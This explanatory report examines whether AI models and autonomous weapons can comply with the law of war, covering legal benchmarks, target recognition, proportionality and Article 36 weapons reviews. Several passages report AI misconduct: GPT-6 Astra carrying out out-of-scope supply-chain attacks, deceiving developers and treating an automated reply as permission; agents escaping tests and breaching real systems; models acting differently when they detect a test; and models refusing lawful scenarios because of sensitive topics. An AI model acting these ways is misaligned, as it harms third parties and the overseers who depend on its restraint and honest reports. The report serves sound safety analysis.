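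*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models' knowledge of American military rules with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Average scores ranged from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. None of these models was a leading one in 2026, so the best current models probably do at least as well.

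The questions are fairly easy, though. One asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and one of the wrong answers is that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. Another asks which official should answer a query about a general's financial disclosure form. The test therefore measures whether a model recognises a rule when the question makes clear which rule applies. Scores were lower on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. A few models refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their filters against violence, and a robot soldier with that fault might refuse an ordinary order.

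### Applying the law to a battle

The main WARBENCH test is much closer to what a commander does. It has 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The model plays a tactical commander and must draft a plan. The legal problems include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings, but nobody tells the model which rule matters. Li and colleagues tested nine models in January and February 2026.

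| Model | Identified the legal limits | Complied with the legal limits | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
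| Phi-3 Mini (small) | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. The leading models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection.

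Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to identify that a rule applies. The models that identified more limits complied more often, but that alone is weak evidence, since a better model would probably do better at both. Their experiment with reasoning is stronger evidence. When five of the models reasoned before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5 per cent. The written reasoning often included checks that a target wasn't a protected site.

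The differences between the top few models' scores are too small to rely on. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also served as the judges, using the lawyers' checklists, and in the trial on 27 cases each disagreed with the human experts at least 7 per cent of the time. But such errors can't explain the much wider gap between large and small models. The study also compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether they do better or worse than human officers.

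The models' refusals had little to do with the law. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad. Their developers had apparently trained them to avoid a sensitive subject. A robot that refused orders for this reason would disobey lawful orders where the subject was sensitive and obey unlawful ones elsewhere.

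### When the task pushes the other way

Nobody in those scenarios pressured the model to break the law. Such pressure can come from a superior who gives an illegal order or from a goal that is easier to reach illegally.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied a mild version of this pressure in civilian office work. It gave seven models 600 harmless requests that they could carry out legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55 per cent of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38 per cent. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws and telling it to comply made almost no difference, so ignorance of the law was probably not its main problem.

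These models are old, and the study has weaknesses. The researchers left out runs in which a model didn't use the necessary software tool, and in one category only about 30 per cent of runs remained. They also report a gap of 27.4 points between the best and worst models, but their own results show a gap of 17.2. Even so, the study is a useful warning against assuming that a robot will follow a law just because someone has loaded the text into it.

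*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put AI models in command of countries in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and cities. Each model played 30 simulations. Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in about a sixth of them, GPT-4o in a third and LLaMA 3.1 in two-thirds.

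Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes, or about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. Few of its decisions were plainly illegal, but most of its simulations included at least one. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets, such as power stations, rose from about 17 in the early turns to 28 in the late ones. The death estimates are rough averages from past attacks, and choosing from a menu of actions is a crude substitute for commanding a war. Even so, a short test might miss a model that starts cautiously and becomes more violent as a conflict goes on.

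There appears to be no published study of whether a leading model would refuse a commander's illegal order in a realistic military simulation. This is a serious gap because the case for law-following robots depends on that refusal. The best available evidence on current models comes from agents that ignored the limits of a computer security test.

### GPT-6 Astra exceeds its authority

On 28 September 2026, AISI published tests of Astra in simulations. AISI had switched off the separate classifiers that normally block hacking, to see what the model itself would do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, tampering with software that other people rely on and that was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older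 GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra also deceived the simulated developers who maintained the software.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the local environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. A robot soldier that behaved similarly, if told to hold a bridge, might cross a border to destroy the artillery shelling it.

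Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This habit would be dangerous in a robot soldier. It would be safer to build in the Australian rule for soldiers with ambiguous orders, who are told to ask and then follow the law if they get no clear answer.

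OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both findings could be true, because most programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to create situations in which a model might. Completing an attack also takes skill, so some of the increase may come from Astra succeeding where a weaker model would have tried and failed. AISI's figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use. But an army would care most about the rare situation in which breaking the rules helps the mission, and OpenAI's average is weak evidence of how Astra would behave in it.

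AI agents have also escaped from tests and broken into real systems. In July 2026 the software platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by AI agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal security tests. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.

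OpenAI then held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the behaviour AISI found. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI evidently thought the problem serious enough to delay the model, but we can't tell from the delay how often the model overstepped.

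By 1 December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run it completed. The test was run with the safeguards off and measured hacking skill, not whether the model would stay within its authority. But a more skilled model can do more damage if it ignores its limits.

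### Models that recognise a test

AISI says the main weakness of its results is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its own tests.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, because training has taught it what graders want to see, or worse, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified its attacks as not dangerous or not forbidden. If it did so because it had noticed the simulation, AISI's figure might be too high. AISI still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

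For a weapon, the more worrying error is a good test result that doesn't carry over to combat. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot recognises 80 per cent of its tests as tests and always obeys the law in those, but breaks the law in 10 per cent of the rest. Testers would see violations in only 2 per cent of all tests (0.2 × 10 per cent), but the rate in battle would be 10 per cent if the robot never mistook combat for a test. Running more tests wouldn't reveal the error, because it would only measure the 2 per cent more precisely.

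A robot might be more careful in tests than in real use without intending to deceive anyone, because it has learned to be careful only on training grounds, where the villages are empty and the injured are actors. Deliberate deception is also possible in principle. Lichkovski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models pretended to share their trainers' aims or did badly on tests on purpose.

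Removing the obvious clues from a test may not stop a model from recognising the war behind it. Li and colleagues replaced the names of countries in their scenarios, yet the commercial models still refused those linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests that they could tell which war it was. The researchers also threw out scenarios that a model seemed to have memorised, but their most rigorous check worked only on models whose internal calculations they could see. The top scores in WARBENCH might therefore partly reflect what the models remembered about real wars.

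### From a data centre to a robot

These findings have little bearing on the Phalanx or the Harpy, which don't reason in language and can't think of a new way to reach a goal. They matter for a robot soldier or a future drone that carries a language model. The leading models run in data centres and may take a long time over a hard problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the company network took 15.4 hours. A robot under fire would have seconds to act. It might also have no radio link to a data centre and have to rely on a model small enough to run on its own computer.

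Li and colleagues ran their three small models on a gaming laptop, as a rough substitute for such a computer. At full precision the models took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision and almost never met a five-second limit. Engineers can compress a model, making it smaller and faster, by storing its numbers less precisely. The most heavily compressed versions took 17 to 20 seconds and met the limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. Compression also greatly reduced the models' compliance with the law. Phi-3 Mini's compliance fell from 35 to 12 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 31 to 7.5. Qwen3.5-4B kept about four-fifths of its tactical score but lost more than 60 per cent of its compliance score. An army that tested the full model and then fielded a compressed one could therefore deploy a much more dangerous machine without noticing in ordinary exercises.

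Battlefield information can also be incomplete or contradictory. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical decisions scored 0.84 with complete reports, 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and 0.48 when 40 per cent of it contradicted other reports. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, or to rely on simple facts such as the number of troops. They generally didn't become more cautious or ask questions. These scores measure tactics, not legality, but a commander who ignores a report of civilians in a building can't properly judge whether attacking it is lawful.

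Some of these problems should shrink. The small models were general-purpose products, two of them from 2024. An army could train a newer model specifically on the law of armed conflict, and onboard computers will improve. A robot would also have fewer ways to exceed its authority than an agent with open internet access, especially if separate hardware kept its weapon from firing outside an approved area.

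It would therefore make sense to do as much of the legal reasoning as possible before a mission. A large model could help lawyers find difficult cases in an operation, such as a clinic near the route or a local habit of carrying rifles at weddings, and the lawyers could turn their conclusions into operating limits and short checklists. The robot's own computer would then have less to work out, but the robot would still meet situations nobody had foreseen. On present evidence, a small model shouldn't decide whether to open fire in them.

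## Can a machine tell whom it may lawfully attack?

Legal reasoning can only be as good as the facts it starts from. The language models in the previous section were given written accounts of battles that already described the soldiers and buildings. A weapon's software has to infer such facts from images, heat and radio signals. These are often good enough to identify a warship or a hostile radar, but they are much less reliable for determining whether the law protects a person, which can depend on what the person is doing, why, and whether they have just surrendered.

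### Combatants, and civilians who fight

Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends first on their status. In a war between states, members of the enemy's armed forces are combatants, with exceptions such as medics and chaplains, and may be attacked even when asleep or unarmed. A camera can detect a uniform, a rifle or an armoured vehicle at close enough range in decent light. But carrying a rifle doesn't make someone a combatant. Farmers and shop guards carry rifles in many countries, and members of armed groups often fight in ordinary clothes.

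Recognition software therefore relies on visible features that stand in for legally relevant facts. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls these proxy features and argues that a weapon's reliability depends on how closely they correspond to those facts. The Harpy matches the radar signal itself, but software trained on pictures of soldiers may have learned to look for backpacks or groups of young men. American doctrine doesn't let soldiers attack someone merely for being male and of military age, but a machine could end up selecting targets on that basis without anyone having programmed it to.

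A civilian loses his protection from attack for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities. As with the weapons thief in the first section, the same movements can be innocent or hostile. A man digging beside a road at night, for example, may be burying a bomb or clearing a blocked drain. A thermal camera can show the digging and, if it stays on him, may also show him unrolling a coil of wire. But only someone who knows the village could say that the drain floods every spring.

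Courts expect attackers to verify that a person is a lawful target. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court required the army to have "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian's identity and activity before targeting him for taking part in hostilities. As Sari recounts, the court described this burden as heavy.

### Surrender and wounds

A combatant can gain protection from attack within seconds, by surrendering or by being wounded so badly that he cannot defend himself. There is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium regard a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands may briefly look, to a sensor, like one about to shoot. The behaviour of wounded soldiers varies even more. One may lie unconscious, another may wave his arms in pain, and a third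 may crawl towards the enemy's lines to get help.

Engineers can solve part of this problem by training software to hold fire when it detects raised hands or a body that has stopped moving. Such software would sometimes spare a sniper who was lying still. The harder cases are those with faint signs, such as a man in smoke who has dropped a rifle the camera never detected. Even if a drone's software recognises a surrender, the drone may be unable to turn away in the last second of its dive.

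The ICRC also warns that swarms of weapons that couldn't recognise surrender or wounds would be likely to kill many people who were already out of the fight. Depending on the circumstances, releasing them could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, because it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which they wouldn't carry a significant risk of violations.

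### How much doubt is too much

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is one. It also requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to ensure that every target was lawful, so an honest mistake after proper checks doesn't break the rule.

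States disagree about how certain an attacker has to be. Sari compares several standards:

| Source of the standard | Certainty it requires |
|---|---|
| The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
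| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Critics of the ICRC's standard say intelligence in war is almost never that complete. Sari thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger a misidentification would create, and that it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold.

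On that approach, a machine should often have to meet a higher standard than a soldier. An army may consider the danger to its own troops when deciding whether it is feasible to gather more information. A drone with nobody on board can fly closer or wait longer without putting a pilot at risk, so its commander cannot use that risk to justify attacking on weak evidence.

A machine can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. Some lawyers object that "doubt" describes a human state of mind, so only people can apply the rule. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what must happen when information is insufficient, without specifying who must make that judgment. He seems right, since a civilian is equally safe whether a person or a program holds fire. But holding fire below a set level works only if the machine's confidence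 is a good guide to how often it is right.

### Twenty combatants in a thousand

A recognition system can classify nearly everyone correctly and still be wrong about half of the people it flags as combatants. Suppose a drone searches a town of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. Its software detects 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. It would flag 19 combatants (0.95 × 20) and about 20 civilians (0.02 × 980 = 19.6).

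About half of the people it flags are civilians, because there are so many more civilians for it to be wrong about. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The same software would do far better against 20 enemy warships in waters without any civilian traffic:

| | People in a town | Warships in closed waters |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets present | 20 | 20 |
| Civilians or civilian ships present | 980 | 0 |
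| Lawful targets flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Civilians or civilian ships flagged | about 20 | 0 |
| Chance that a flagged target is lawful | 49% | 100% |

The software is no better at recognising things in the second case. It makes no mistakes about civilian ships because there are none in the area, and if 980 fishing boats sailed in, it would wrongly flag about 20 of them. Avoiding these mistakes therefore depends mostly on the commander knowing that the waters are empty.

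In the town, a person flagged by this software is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a combatant, so the flag would narrowly fail even Norway's standard. A commander who heard only that the system was "98 per cent accurate on civilians" might easily believe that the person was more likely to be a combatant. For only one in a hundred flagged people to be civilians, the software would have to flag only about one civilian in 5,100, roughly a hundredth of its current rate.

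A commander can get much of that improvement by changing where the drone searches. If it covers only a trench line with 20 combatants and 5 civilians, it will on average flag 19 combatants and 0.1 civilians, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags will be wrong. This is another reason to prefer the operating limits described earlier, although someone has to know who is in the trench.

If the drone examines everyone in the town ten times and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18 per cent of the civilians, or roughly 180 people, at least once (1 − 0.98^10). Engineers could require two matches in a row before an attack, which would cut the average number of civilians flagged from about 20 to 0.4 while still flagging 18 of the combatants. But errors are seldom independent in practice. A length of irrigation pipe that looks like a rifle in one image will probably look like a rifle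 in the next.

### What is known about accuracy in the field

Few public figures show how well machines recognise targets in real conditions, and the best-known ones are old. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on a US Air Force experiment with software that searched for missiles. When the images came from a different sensor at a different angle, the software was right only about 25 per cent of the time, though its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90 per cent. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in an American army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing imagery, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and about 30 per cent in snow.

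Recognition software has improved since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to how a good system would perform in 2026. They also concern missiles and tanks, not people, who can surrender or change sides. The Air Force result still matters for the rule on doubt, because holding fire at low confidence doesn't prevent a wrongful attack when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

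Recognizing targets is harder in war than in peacetime trials. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, decoys and unexpected interactions with other weapons among the reasons, and argues that commanders need to understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect the sensors. If the enemy disguises its launchers under farm tarpaulins, engineers can loosen the software's criteria to find them, but the software will then flag more real farm vehicles.

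Some systems might also change after lawyers have approved them. Sari notes that the maker of the SPICE-250 says the weapon learns the characteristics of its targets before a strike. A weapon that adjusted its own target profile, or how certain a match must be, would come close to revising the legal judgement people had made for it.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Both armies fighting in Ukraine routinely use recognition software, so the war should provide newer evidence. Two attacks have become well known, but neither shows how often such software mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

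In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front and switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. Nobody could watch their video or call them off. Operators sent piloted drones to look afterwards and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

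If this is accurate, people chose the area and the mode, and the machines chose the individual victims. But the evidence is weak. 24 Канал reports that nobody has published footage of the attack or any other proof of what the drones did. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had run the test and that he wasn't there. The people who reviewed the results inferred the cause of death from what they found later, on a battlefield where soldiers were dying in many other ways.

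ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a manufacturer's claim, which seems the right way to treat it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and writes that the drones killed at least two combatants. That may well be true, but Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and has said that he would very much like to use fully autonomous ones.

Even if the account were fully confirmed, we would learn little about how well the drones can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones found in the area would be dead. If only Russian soldiers were there, the attack could have spared civilians purely because of its location. Nobody has reported whether the drones could have recognised a wounded man, or a civilian who had stayed behind. Ars Technica noted it was also unclear how well the drones chose and hit targets compared with human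 pilots.

Treating everyone in an area as a target is legally risky even at the front. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, was tried for attacks on civilians, and his defence argued that the zones under fire were military in character. In 2009 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that argument and held that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. Being in a trench is still strong evidence that a person is a soldier. Being in a half-empty town behind the trench is weaker evidence, and neither location is evidence that the person is still able to fight.

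Kokhanovskyy says the test never led to wider use because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He told New Scientist that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, said his unit doesn't use systems that choose and strike targets without an operator. A 2021 report by UN experts suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed that it had killed anyone.

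The evidence about human involvement is better for the Zaporizhzhia attack, described in the section on responsibility. A Russian drone on its way to a petrol station's propane tanks hit a building and killed three civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing the New York Times, writes that forensic analysis found no link to an operator but did find a commercially available Nvidia chip that the drone used to steer itself.

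On this account, the three civilians died because the drone flew badly and, without a link, no pilot could steer it away, not because the software mistook them for a target. A piloted drone can also hit a building, so the deaths don't show whether the software could recognise a propane tank.

A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if it contributes to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Software that identifies every propane tank perfectly might still have no information about whose vehicles the station serves. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object like this is civilian.

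The ICRC would handle such cases by limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would exclude objects that are military only because of their location, use or intended purpose, such as a hotel that houses troops for a week. That limit would have ruled out the petrol station as a target. It also suits sensors, which can recognise a tank by its appearance but can't easily distinguish a hotel full of soldiers from one full of tourists.

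### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

Attacking even a correctly identified target may be unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Software can help estimate that harm, but it needs data on the weapon's blast effects, the strength of the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be inside at the time of the attack. Arkin's governor made a simple calculation of this kind from figures people supplied. A better program could use live images, though it might still miss a family in a cellar.

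The ICRC argues that attackers must count all reasonably foreseeable harm to civilians, including indirect harm. For example, if a strike on a power line will shut down the ventilators in a hospital ten kilometres away, the attacker must count the harm to the patients. A program could do this if it had a good map of the electricity network.

Military advantage is much harder to put into software, because no sensor measures it. Suppose a family lives beside a bridge that a tank brigade needs to cross to relieve a besieged town. On Monday it is the only crossing, so destroying it might save the besieging army from defeat. By Wednesday the brigade has built two more crossings, and losing the bridge would delay it by only an hour. The bridge looks the same on both days and the family is still there, but an attack that might be proportionate on Monday could easily be excessive on Wednesday.

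A designer could give every bridge a fixed value, but the program would then reach the same answer on both days. It would be better for a commander to update the value every hour, but the commander would then be making the judgement, and a weapon wouldn't receive the update if the enemy had jammed its link.

The value of a target can also depend on a plan that involves many others. Destroying one air-defence radar may be worth a great deal if aircraft are about to fly through the gap, but very little if commanders have cancelled the raid. Several states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes, such as a group of drones attacking the radars of one air-defence system. Strikes on unrelated targets found during the same flight don't qualify, so each must be justified separately.

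The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a commander can assess every strike before launch, as the first section described, and their disagreement extends to this judgement. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, much as laying a mine creates certain legal duties before anyone steps on it. Sari answers that if the weapon selects the target, the proportionality rule applies only after launch. The same is true of the duty to choose the target whose attack would endanger civilians least when several offer a similar advantage.

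Sari's account fits the wording of these rules better, but it leaves the commander to work out how the judgement can be made after launch. The weapon could send its images back to a person, which takes time and needs a working link. It could make the judgement itself, but current systems cannot do this. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians or their property are at risk, which would make it less useful, as the first section describes. For a weapon that operates under jamming among civilians, only breaking off is both possible and reasonably safe today.

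The duty to take precautions also requires attackers to keep their information current. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him before attacking. Tracking software could follow the Norwegian rule fairly well by cancelling the attack whenever it lost track of the person. An empty headquarters is harder to detect, because the building looks the same and the news that the staff have left may come from an intercepted phone call.

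The ICRC adds that technical features such as a timer that deactivates the weapon don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If the attacker can feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene or allows a warning to civilians, it may have to do so. Sari similarly accepts that people must verify a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than a machine, all else being equal. But if the delay from human checking would destroy the military advantage, he thinks the law allows a machine to do all the verification, provided it meets the required level of certainty and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

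### Artillery among the farms

Arguments about these rules tend to stay abstract. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to make them concrete with *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), which gives governments cases involving lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to work through. It contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, covering wars between states and wars involving armed groups, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). Each scenario comes with detailed legal questions but, by design, no answers. Countries can add their own doctrine and laws, so two armies may reach different conclusions about the same attack.

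The following invented scenario has the same basic form. Two states are at war, and one has hidden several self-propelled guns in a farming district. Most residents have left, but some families are still driving out on tractors with loaded trailers. The opposing commander has a weapon that can circle the district for forty minutes, recognise self-propelled guns from images and attack them. She expects jamming to cut her link to it after ten minutes. She also has a piloted drone on a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, but it can reach only half of the district.

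The ICRC would accept artillery as a type of target, because it is military by nature, but not the mission as planned. Its proposed treaty would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and existing law already requires the commander to assess every strike the weapon might make in forty minutes. She can't do that while families are moving along the roads. She might manage it if the weapon were limited to a few fields with no houses or roads, and to the ten minutes in which she can still cancel an attack. Where the piloted drone can do the job, she may have to use it instead.

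On Sari's analysis, the commander can decide in advance that self-propelled guns are lawful targets and leave the weapon to confirm that a particular object is one. She needs good evidence that it won't confuse a gun with a tractor and trailer. She also needs to plan for a gun parked beside a farmhouse. Nobody can judge proportionality for the weapon after the link fails, so it would have to break off in that case, though it could attack a gun in an open field. Sari would also expect her to use the piloted drone if it could check a target more reliably and in time.

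A supporter of machine precision would ask what happens if she uses neither. If she would otherwise shell the whole district for an hour, a weapon that dives only on objects that look like guns might save many lives. It could also risk holding its fire when in doubt, as Arkin argued of robots generally. If the weapon endangered fewer civilians than any other feasible way of stopping the guns, the duty to take precautions would be a reason to use it.

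This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on comparing the weapon with an hour of shelling, and almost anything is more precise than that. The duty is to minimise harm among the feasible options, which include using the piloted drone for half the district and perhaps then waiting until the families have gone. The supporter also has to show that the weapon is precise in this district, among tractors and under jamming, which the next section discusses. Human pilots' decisions need scrutiny too, as the 2021 Kabul strike showed.

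Suppose the weapon finds a gun in an open field just as its crew climb out and raise their hands. The gun is still a military object, but the crew may no longer be attacked. A pilot who saw them could wait until they had walked clear, but a weapon that recognises only guns will dive anyway. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people wouldn't by itself prevent this, because the weapon is aimed at an object. Limiting weapons to military hardware makes mistakes about surrender less frequent but doesn't eliminate them, because there are usually people in or near the hardware.

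The ICRC and Sari recommend fairly similar limits for this commander. She should keep the weapon in open fields, have people check targets where they can do it better, and make the weapon break off near civilians. Their disagreement matters more for future machines, because Sari would let a machine verify human targets if it became good enough, while the ICRC would ban it from attacking people however well it performed. Sari describes existing law more accurately, but the ICRC's limits are a better guide to what an army should trust today's machines to do. A robot soldier could not do an infantryman's job within those limits, because that job is largely to fight other people.

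## How can a weapon's legal compliance be tested before it is fielded?

Before an army fields a new weapon, lawyers can review whether the army could use it lawfully, and engineers can test how it behaves. The commander in the farming district depends on both, because she can't find out for herself whether her weapon confuses a self-propelled gun with a tractor. Testing can answer such questions fairly well for a weapon with a narrow task in familiar surroundings, but this is much harder for a weapon that will work among many kinds of people and places. Showing that wrongful attacks are rare takes thousands of trials, and new surroundings or new software can make the results obsolete.

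### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each state party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). Some of the governments that negotiated the Protocol wanted an international body to judge new weapons, but Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the idea won little support, so each state reviews its own.

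Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, illustrates the steps of a legal review with an uncrewed vehicle whose machine gun selects its own targets. The reviewers first confirm that the vehicle is a new weapon. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it, as treaties do for biological weapons. If they find none, they apply the general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They consider the vehicle's normal or expected use and disregard possible misuse.

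The reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Suppose tests show that the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does far worse at speed on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan would have the reviewers give commanders a checklist. Engineers could go further and turn the conditions into operating limits, so that the gun locks whenever the vehicle exceeds a certain speed.

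Article 36 requires a review only against international law. A review limited to this could clear a robot soldier for foreign battlefields without considering the Fourth Amendment or the German constitution's limits on using the army at home. Buchan reads the article as including human rights law, which overlaps with some of those protections. But a state that wanted to use the robots at home would need a further review against its own constitution and criminal law.

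### Who reviews weapons

A state may give a weapon's legal review to a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would have the expertise to review a complicated AI system. Reviewers have to understand the evidence, though they need not be engineers. For an autonomous weapon, that evidence includes its technical specifications, how its makers trained the software, and the results of tests and computer modelling.

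The manufacturer often has most of this evidence, and Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and trade secrets can keep it from the reviewers. A state that buys a weapon can't simply accept the seller's assurances or another government's review, so it should secure access to the test data before signing the contract.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but few appear to conduct the reviews. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, and Buchan still uses that figure. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a review was thorough.

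The United States never joined the Protocol and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons and weapon systems. A later administration could therefore weaken the reviews without breaching Article 36. The policy is also narrower than Article 36 because it doesn't cover means and methods of warfare in general. The ICRC argues that all states must review new weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan agrees that this duty requires a review before a weapon enters service, but not one as early or as broad as Article 36 requires.

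### Why autonomy gives the reviewers more to decide

A lawyer reviewing a rifle considers whether its bullets cause needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it, but the soldier decides whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, the software does some of the soldier's checking after launch, so reviewers have to judge in advance whether it will check well enough. Goussac and Liivoja note that reviews have traditionally centred on the rules about weapons themselves, but that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions may become relevant when a weapon uses AI.

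In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) say reviewers should concentrate on the autonomous functions that these rules govern. They mention M113 armoured carriers that the Australian military and BAE Systems were adapting to run with or without a crew. If someone fitted such a carrier with a self-targeting gun, the lawyers could mostly set aside the tracks and engine and examine the software that controls when the gun fires.

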